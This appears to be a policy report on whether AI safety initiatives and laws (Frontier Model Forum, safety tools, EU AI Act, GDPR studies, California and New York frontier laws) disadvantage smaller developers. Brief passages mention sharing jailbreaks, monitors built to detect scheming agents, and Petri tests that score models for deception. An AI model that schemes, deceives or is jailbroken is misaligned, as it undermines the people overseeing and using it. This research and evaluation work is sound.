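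The agreement could still give members a commercial advantage. If one member discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, the other members can protect their models before attackers learn of it. A non-member has to find the jailbreak itself or wait until somebody publishes it, and until then its product is easier to misuse.

The Forum has good reasons not to publish such material, since attackers would read it too. Antitrust law also requires its members to be careful about what they tell competitors. Neither reason rules out sharing the material with a carefully vetted small company. The Forum plans a trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so smaller developers would have to wait longer.

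*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. This is sensible in an emergency, when officials need to know at once whom to call. But relying on existing channels would also leave the Forum's members better informed than everyone else unless the Forum admitted more companies.

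Felstead suggests that companies share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs more directly. It would let them test faster and more thoroughly than they could otherwise afford to. The Forum's annual report mentions no such scheme.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. Its budget is $12 million. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

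The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, about $330,000 each on average. It invited these recipients rather than holding an open competition. In the second round, in late 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals, so at most about one in ten succeeded. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

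Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, so his figure may include other grants or costs.

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions cover problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses, and many include photographs or microscope images. SecureBio reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. This suggested that models could already give practical help that had previously required an expert, though answering questions is easier than growing a virus. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons.

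Smaller developers can benefit from such tests if they can obtain them, but the fund was not designed around their products. It could support only research on deployed, state-of-the-art models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A university that wanted to study the cheaper models that small companies sell would not have qualified.

The fund has also become less independent of the labs. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent gaps in safety research.

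### Testing software that anyone can use

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024, so developers can use it without asking permission. To run a test, a user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The software then runs the test and records each step. It can also place an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where the agent can attempt a cyberattack without harming anyone. Volunteers and research groups have contributed many ready-made tests.

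A three-person company that has adapted an open-weight model could use Inspect to check whether its changes made the model more likely to help criminals. Simple question-and-answer tests cost little, but tests of agents can be expensive. Suppose the company tests the model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The full test would use a billion tokens and cost $2,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The company could afford this before a major release, but probably not after every small change.

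Expertise is harder to obtain than computing power. A low score is reassuring only if someone skilled has tried to bring out everything the model can do, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its own early tests fell short of this. A small company is unlikely to employ a virologist or professional hacker who can judge whether an answer would work in practice. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well from memory, which only a confidential test would reveal.

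Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests models for bad behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. The user writes a plain-language description of a situation, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company where it works. One model then simulates the people and software in that situation, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation for signs of deception and other problems. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 such situations. A small team can use it to do in hours what would take weeks by hand, but the team has to pay for all three models, read the worst conversations itself and rely on the third model's criteria for misbehaviour.

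OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models, also released in October 2025, help to block harmful content by sorting messages according to rules the user writes. A start-up with a chat service for teenagers could write a page of rules about self-harm, have the model check each message against them, and read its reasons for each decision. If the rules are too strict, the start-up can rewrite them without training a new classifier. The smaller model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

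OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than the safeguard models, and that these models are too slow and costly to check every message on a very large service. A frontier lab can collect labelled examples by monitoring its customers, but a new company has few customers to learn from. Someone also has to write good rules for the models. This is manageable for insults or spam, but separating ordinary virology from weapons work requires a specialist.

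The non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) worked with OpenAI to test these models. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $27 million from backers including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Its free software helps online services find harmful content and send it to human reviewers. The software is most useful to downstream developers, which deal directly with the public and would otherwise have to buy or build such a system.

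MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, offers something closer to a certificate. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in full in December 2024, tests how a chatbot responds to prompts in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime and privacy. It grades each chatbot against fairly small reference models. If the reference models gave unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that gave them to 4% would be graded "Fair", the second-lowest of five grades.

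Anyone can practise on a public sample of 1,200 AILuminate prompts. MLCommons keeps another 12,000 secret to prevent developers from training their models to pass, so a company cannot officially grade itself. That makes the grade more useful to a little-known developer trying to persuade a cautious bank. However, the benchmark covers everyday harms better than the expert-level weapons and hacking risks that concern the Forum.

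### Do smaller developers use these tools?

There appear to be no published figures on how many smaller developers use any of these tools, or on whether their products became safer as a result. Download counts are a poor substitute because a frontier lab may install the same package on thousands of machines, while a start-up may download it once and never run it. Some of the known users are large or well funded, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which used an early version of Petri to test one of Anthropic's models.

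Researchers could survey small companies about which tools they have tried, how many staff hours the tests took, and whether a result ever changed or delayed a release. Without such data, the claim that free tools offset the burden of safety rules is plausible but untested.

Companies that give tools away can benefit too, as OpenAI did from its evaluation platform. If many developers adopt Petri, Anthropic's view of what counts as bad behaviour may become the usual one, which could be good for both safety and Anthropic.

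### Who writes the standards?

On the day the Forum was announced, critics raised the question of industry influence. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, Confino (2023) interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan expected officials to rely on the companies' knowledge of their own models. "There's an information asymmetry that exists, and it's always going to exist," he said. But he held policymakers, who have the power to write the rules, responsible for preventing undue influence.

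Information Age's opinion article *Why big tech shouldn’t dictate AI regulation* went further and suggested that the Forum's aim was to reduce competition. It predicted rules "tailored to the needs of generalist models which rely on massive capital investment", with too little room for alternatives. The prediction is easier to support than the accusation, because six companies that train or sell very large models will naturally recommend methods they can carry out, whatever their motives.

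The Forum's policy of not lobbying is its closest thing to a reply. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the legal form that American trade associations use, and the law would allow it to lobby, but Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum also points to the public benefits of its work, which it limits mainly to severe risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Standards on those subjects would place little burden on a company selling a customer-service chatbot, provided that lawmakers applied them only to the most capable models.

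Even with a ban on lobbying, the Forum can influence government through technical advice. It has sent at least five written comments to the American government. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) offered its members' consensus to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was drafting a standard for testing AI. Officials may find such advice accurate and useful, but smaller developers have no comparable organisation to tell officials where a proposed test would be too expensive.

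No law clearly takes its definition of a frontier model from the Forum. The Californian and European rules start from a compute threshold, while the Forum compares a model's abilities with those of older models. The Forum may have more influence on safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly make these frameworks part of companies' reporting duties. The Forum described what a framework should contain in November 2024, before most of those duties existed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written theirs, so the Forum may have recorded the leaders' practice more than it shaped it.

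A more direct route into official standards opened in 2026. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), announced that INCITS, an accredited American committee, was writing a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to chair a public discussion of it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI invited anyone from industry, government, universities or civil society to take part. The project is more open than the Forum itself, but a company has to spare someone for the work, which is much easier for Microsoft than for a start-up. Such standards are usually voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them.

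OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google, on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, which can reject its rules.

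Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the labs had first wanted federal oversight, so the private authority may be their second choice. Its effect on smaller developers depends largely on who can join and what it costs. Cheap certificates could help little-known companies, but if buyers required certificates that only the largest labs could afford, the founders would have created a barrier to entry without any new law.

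## Europe's privacy law and its code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act has turned some of the labs' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect on competition. Economists have had longer to study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted what companies may do with personal data since 25 May 2018. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

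### Websites kept their largest suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. These vendors often receive personal data, and under the GDPR a website can be liable for a vendor's violations. A website can reduce that risk by using fewer vendors. If websites drop small vendors first, large vendors gain market share.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, looked for this effect on 27,303 websites, drawn from the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software visited the sites 14 times between May and December 2018 through a French connection and recorded which vendors each site used. They compared each site's vendors with those it used just before the law took effect. They had no valid control group, because websites outside Europe must also comply if they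 target Europeans, and some may have changed their practices for all users.

| Measure | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | About zero |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | +0.6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one in the first week, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%. The increase was about as large on websites without a consent tool as on those with one, so it probably came from the websites' choices rather than from users trusting famous names.

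The increases in concentration look larger as percentages than as levels. Advertising vendors' score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rose from 348 to 436, far below the threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The score is low partly because a website often uses several advertising vendors at once. The study also had no price data, so it could not show whether websites ended up paying more.

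Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but this is weak evidence that competition recovers from such rules. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have brought vendors back once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, which makes the later figures hard to interpret, so Johnson and colleagues place most weight on the first week.

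### Google's share

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, before and after the law took effect, which made it possible to allow for existing trends. Google's overall share of the vendor market rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics (measuring visitors' behaviour) and 0.4 points in advertising, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. Google lost some business in absolute terms, but its overall share grew because other vendors lost more.

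The researchers had hoped to compare websites covered by the GDPR with websites outside its scope, but even sites based outside Europe with non-European audiences cut their use of vendors. Vendor use did not change significantly at piracy sites, which have little reason to obey any privacy law. This supports the view that the GDPR caused the cuts at other sites, though the researchers are cautious about claiming that it did.

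Peukert and colleagues estimated that concentration rose by only 1.7%, while Johnson and colleagues estimated 17%. Much of this gap comes from the starting point. The first team measured an increase of 16 points from a base of 951, and the second measured 25 points from a base of 146. The teams also defined market shares differently, and Peukert's main data came from computers in California, which would have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors. Both teams found that the largest vendor gained, but their results do not support a single figure for how much.

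Peukert's data end six months after the law took effect. By then the total number of vendor connections was growing at its old rate again, but from a lower level. Websites' use of outside vendors' cookies (small files that can identify a visitor) remained lower. Less popular websites made larger cuts.

### Did the law remove a third of all apps?

The largest estimate of harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

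The apps that disappeared had few users, about 3% of the market. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps fell. Using a model of how people choose between apps, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

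This study had no control group either. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. The researchers took this as a sign that the GDPR had affected apps worldwide, but a cause unrelated to Europe could also explain it.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed such a cause. At the time, Google was removing outdated apps and apps that broke its privacy rules from its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store showed no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing did not fit, but they did not discuss the removal of outdated apps. They also pointed out that apps requesting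 sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as other apps, but removing apps that broke Google's privacy rules could have produced the same pattern.

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies had no effect. The number stayed low in Google's store, which gained only about 60,000 apps a quarter in 2020, compared with roughly 200,000 before the law. The decline began before May 2018, so some of it may reflect a maturing market, but developers had known since 2016 that the law was coming.

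In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These figures leave out developers who had already gone out of business. The study counts apps rather than companies, so it shows that the GDPR probably discouraged new products but doesn't show that large developers took customers from small ones.

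### Why AI rules may work differently

The GDPR applies to almost every company, from a village shop with a mailing list to Google, and the fixed costs of complying burdened small companies most. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only to companies that train or heavily modify such models, and the strictest duties apply to very few of them. A small developer not subject to the strictest duties avoids their cost while its largest competitors pay it, which is the opposite of the GDPR's effect.

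Large vendors gained under the GDPR mainly because customers preferred them, and the same could happen with general-purpose AI. A hospital choosing a model for a diagnostic product needs documents from the model's maker to satisfy its own regulator. It may decide that a frontier lab with a legal department is safer than a start-up, even if the start-up has fewer duties. Researchers could look for this effect by recording which models European companies build on before and after the Commission starts to issue fines.

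### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. A model counts if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. There are two tiers of duties:

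| | Ordinary general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | All general-purpose models | Those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and others that the Commission designates |
| Main duties | Keep technical documents, inform downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | All the ordinary duties, plus testing for dangers, reducing them, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |
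| Free and open-source models | Exempt from the technical documents and from informing downstream developers | No exemption |

A model that reaches the 10^25 threshold is presumed to belong in the higher tier. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is not dangerous enough for that tier. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the higher tier, for instance because it has very many business users.

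Few companies train models on this scale. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and estimated that they included Large 2 from Mistral, which had far less money than OpenAI or Google. The threshold therefore exempts most small developers but applies to a challenger as soon as it tries to compete at the frontier. The Act allows the Commission to raise the threshold as computing becomes cheaper.

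### Firms that modify someone else's model

A downstream developer that adapts a model could in principle become its legal maker and take on a maker's duties. To prevent this from happening to thousands of small firms, the Commission's guidelines apply those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If a firm exceeds that threshold with an ordinary model, its documentation needs to cover only the modification.

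For example, training an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. A start-up that trains the model further on a billion tokens of medical records uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. It would have to do 5,000 times as much training to reach a third of the computation used for the original model.

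This protects nearly all ordinary adaptation, but computing power is a crude measure of danger. Someone could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it briefly and stay far below the threshold. The rule also does not exempt the start-up from the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device.

### The 2026 changes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin a week later. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Many downstream developers therefore got more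 time to comply, but frontier labs got no extra time for their duties as model makers.

The amendments also extend some of the Act's help for small firms to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but employ fewer than 750 people and have a yearly turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. They can use simpler technical documents, get priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and face lower limits on fines. This reduces the jump in costs when a growing firm stops counting as small.

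Small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified version of the AI Act's quality management system, a set of written procedures for building and checking high-risk products, if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten employees could use it. The condition excludes some start-ups that might want the simplified system. A start-up can lose access if a large company owns a quarter of it, and selling such a stake is a common way to fund AI development.

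Most of this help concerns high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. Under the original Act, regulators should offer small developers of general-purpose models simpler ways to comply, but these developers get no general exemption. Fines for breaching the rules on these models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the Act caps a small firm's fine at a percentage of revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is lower, but the original text did not extend this protection to developers of general-purpose models. In theory, a developer with €20 million in revenue could be fined €15 million, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

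The 2026 changes also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own model. The office can inspect the company's premises and recover the cost of investigating a breach. A downstream developer that builds a similar product on someone else's model generally remains under national authorities. A frontier lab therefore deals with one well-informed regulator for both its model and its chatbot, while a start-up selling across Europe may have to deal with several that interpret the rules differently.

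ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomed the changes, saying they address several of its members' concerns about disproportionate duties. ACT is a trade group for small software companies, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding, so its view is not purely that of small firms.

### Drafting the code of practice

The EU's AI Act describes the duties of model makers only in general terms. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. About 1,000 people and organisations took part from September 2024. The experts published three drafts before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

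The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, companies must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and test for four dangers: weapons that could kill large numbers of people, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. They must also let outside evaluators test a model, unless it is as safe as one that has already passed or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

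These measures closely resemble what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing, so a company that had written a framework in 2023 had less left to do than a newcomer. The similarity does not prove that the labs controlled the drafting, because Bengio and other safety researchers had wanted such measures for their own reasons.

The labs had better access than most participants. The experts drafting the code held separate workshops for model makers, including Mistral and other European companies as well as the large American ones. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that civil society groups had much less opportunity to discuss the text. Small downstream developers could send written comments and attend the large meetings. In response to concerns about small firms, the drafters invited those firms to ask the AI Office for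 help with the most demanding tests.

The largest companies disagreed over whether to sign the code, which suggests that they had not written it to suit themselves. Google and Meta had both criticised earlier drafts. Google signed the whole code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included small European developers such as Pleias, but no major Chinese lab.

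Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. A small company may have more to gain from signing than a large one, because the code saves it from working out its own way to comply. The Commission also warned that companies that did not sign might face more requests for information. Meta can more easily afford lawyers to answer them than a start-up can.

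Signing the code offers less legal protection than many companies wanted. The European Union stated in the 2026 regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the AI Act. It also removed the Commission's power to make the code binding on everyone. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act.

### What compliance costs

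The best-known cost estimates are for high-risk systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, so the accompanying study did not estimate the cost of such duties.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute, led that study, and the Commission, which wanted the law passed, paid for it. CEPS listed the tasks a company would have to do and multiplied the hours they would take by typical wages. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

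The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the study's figures. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from large technology companies.

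CEPS objected that the think tank had applied the extra costs to all spending on AI, although only a small part of that spending would go to high-risk systems. Many companies also had a quality management system already, for example because they made medical devices. The estimate of €400,000 is nearly the same as CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. It is therefore a plausible worst case for a firm without such a system, but a poor guide to the average firm's costs.

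At that worst-case price, a company with €10 million in turnover would spend 4% of it in the first year. This supports the worry about small downstream developers. But it is weak evidence of the costs for small model makers, whose ordinary duties are mostly paperwork, or for Mistral, which has to pay for outside evaluators and tests of weapons knowledge. Both estimates are forecasts from 2021, and nobody has been able to compare them with actual costs because the high-risk duties have not yet begun.

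### When weak rules make products less safe

European lawmakers had to decide how to divide duties between labs and the downstream developers that use their models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analysed this choice with a game between a lab that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. The game has four steps:

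1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The lab and the specialist agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The lab decides how much to invest in the model.
4. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The full model covers performance as well as safety. In its simplest version, which covers only safety, the profits are:

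Lab: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the lab's model and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the lab receives a share δ of it. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes, multiplied by c₀ for the lab and c₁ for the company that finishes the product, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

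Suppose that r is 2, both costs are 1, and the companies have agreed to split the revenue equally. Each then earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product. The table shows what they would do under different rules:

| Rule | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
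| Model must reach 1 and finished product 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A minimum of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded that level. Without the rule, any safety work the lab skipped would be missing from the product, and the lab would lose revenue. With the rule, the lab can do no safety work and rely on the specialist to bring the product up to the legal minimum. The specialist does this work because a profit of 0.09 is better than none, but it loses nearly all of its earlier profit.

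In this example, the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the lab would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Slightly above 1, the rule makes the product safer, but the lab contributes only enough to keep the specialist in business.

Rules for both companies work better because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Both therefore invest too little, even by their own standards. Each would do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. In the example, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third.

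Laufer and colleagues show that rules can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided the lab would invest something in safety without any rules and the specialist would make a profit. In a numerical example with three specialists in different markets, a weak rule that applied only to specialists reduced safety in two of the markets.

These results depend on several assumptions. The economic model treats safety as a single number that regulators can measure and enforce perfectly. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is more plausible for a medical tool than for protection against bioweapons, where most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. It also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the lab leaves out. A small company could add a filter to a chatbot, but it could hardly remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model that it can reach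 only through the lab's servers.

Most importantly, the game has only one lab. In reality, a specialist could switch from an unsafe model to another lab's, which would give each lab a reason to keep investing in safety. Strong competition among labs would therefore weaken the effect. A specialist that had built its whole product around one model would be closer to the game.

The AI Act places duties on both model makers and the downstream firms that build on their models, in line with the economic model. Because of the 2026 delay, most of the downstream duties are not yet in force, but in the example with three markets, a rule for the lab alone still made all three products slightly safer. Rules for downstream firms alone can backfire, and Europe came closer to that arrangement in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed to regulate the uses of AI by law and leave model makers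 to follow codes of conduct. Mistral, then a few months old, had lobbied for lighter rules on model makers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted binding duties for model makers because it feared that the burden would otherwise fall on small downstream firms.

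## State laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have placed nearly all the duties in their frontier AI laws on the largest model makers, whereas Europe divides duties between model makers and the firms that build on their models. California and New York adopted their laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three came after a dispute over SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Start-ups and their investors had argued that SB 1047 would hurt small companies, and the later laws exempt such companies from most or all duties.

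### The four measures compared

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Close to California's |
| Money threshold | More than $100 million of computing power for one model | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
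| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk tests, report serious incidents | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Separate limits for first and later violations |
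| Companies with the full duties | None | Probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | The same, once in force | The same, once in force |

The list of companies is an estimate, because labs rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model. But all five could easily pass the threshold. Even SpaceXAI, which had the fewest chips of the five, could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about five days with the chips Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025. This assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Amazon and Microsoft have more than enough revenue, so the laws also cover them if they train a large enough model of their own.

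New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will offer their models in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm, instead describes an "emerging patchwork". Some details differ. For example, a large developer has 15 days to report most serious incidents to California but only 72 hours to report them to New York. Tracking such differences costs money, but because of the revenue threshold, most of the cost falls on companies that already have legal departments.

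### Would SB 1047 have covered start-ups?

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million, from weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems acting with little supervision. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported on a June open letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and a group of AI start-ups wrote that the bill could "undermine competition". The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) also objected, and its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) mentioned more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020.

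The bill's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of the computing power used for a single model, at market prices. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed case that the threshold would not protect start-ups. It argued that several companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million. But a start-up that raised $150 million and spent half of it on salaries, data and failed experiments would have stayed below the threshold.

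Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, worried more about the future because they expected start-ups and universities to pass the compute threshold soon as computing improved. The final bill largely dealt with this by requiring a model to exceed both the compute threshold and a $100 million training-cost threshold. If the price of 10^26 FLOP had fallen to $20 million, a university could have used that much compute to train a model without becoming subject to the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

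Andreessen Horowitz also wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", which would have affected thousands of downstream developers. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), places the safety duties on a model's "developer". A company that adapts someone else's covered model becomes its developer only if the extra training uses at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and costs more than $10 million in computing power. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $10 million would rent 1,000 chips for about seven months, and few downstream developers train on that scale.

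The firm's concern about adapted models had more basis when it wrote its letter, before the bill's last major amendments. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version had the compute threshold for adapted models but no dollar threshold. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains that Wiener added the $10 million minimum to protect open-source developers, and that no agency could change it. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, but the final text confirms this account.

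### Criminal and civil liability

More than 130 start-up founders claimed in a letter that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called the claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, so a developer could have committed a crime by lying about its tests, but not by making an honest prediction that proved wrong.

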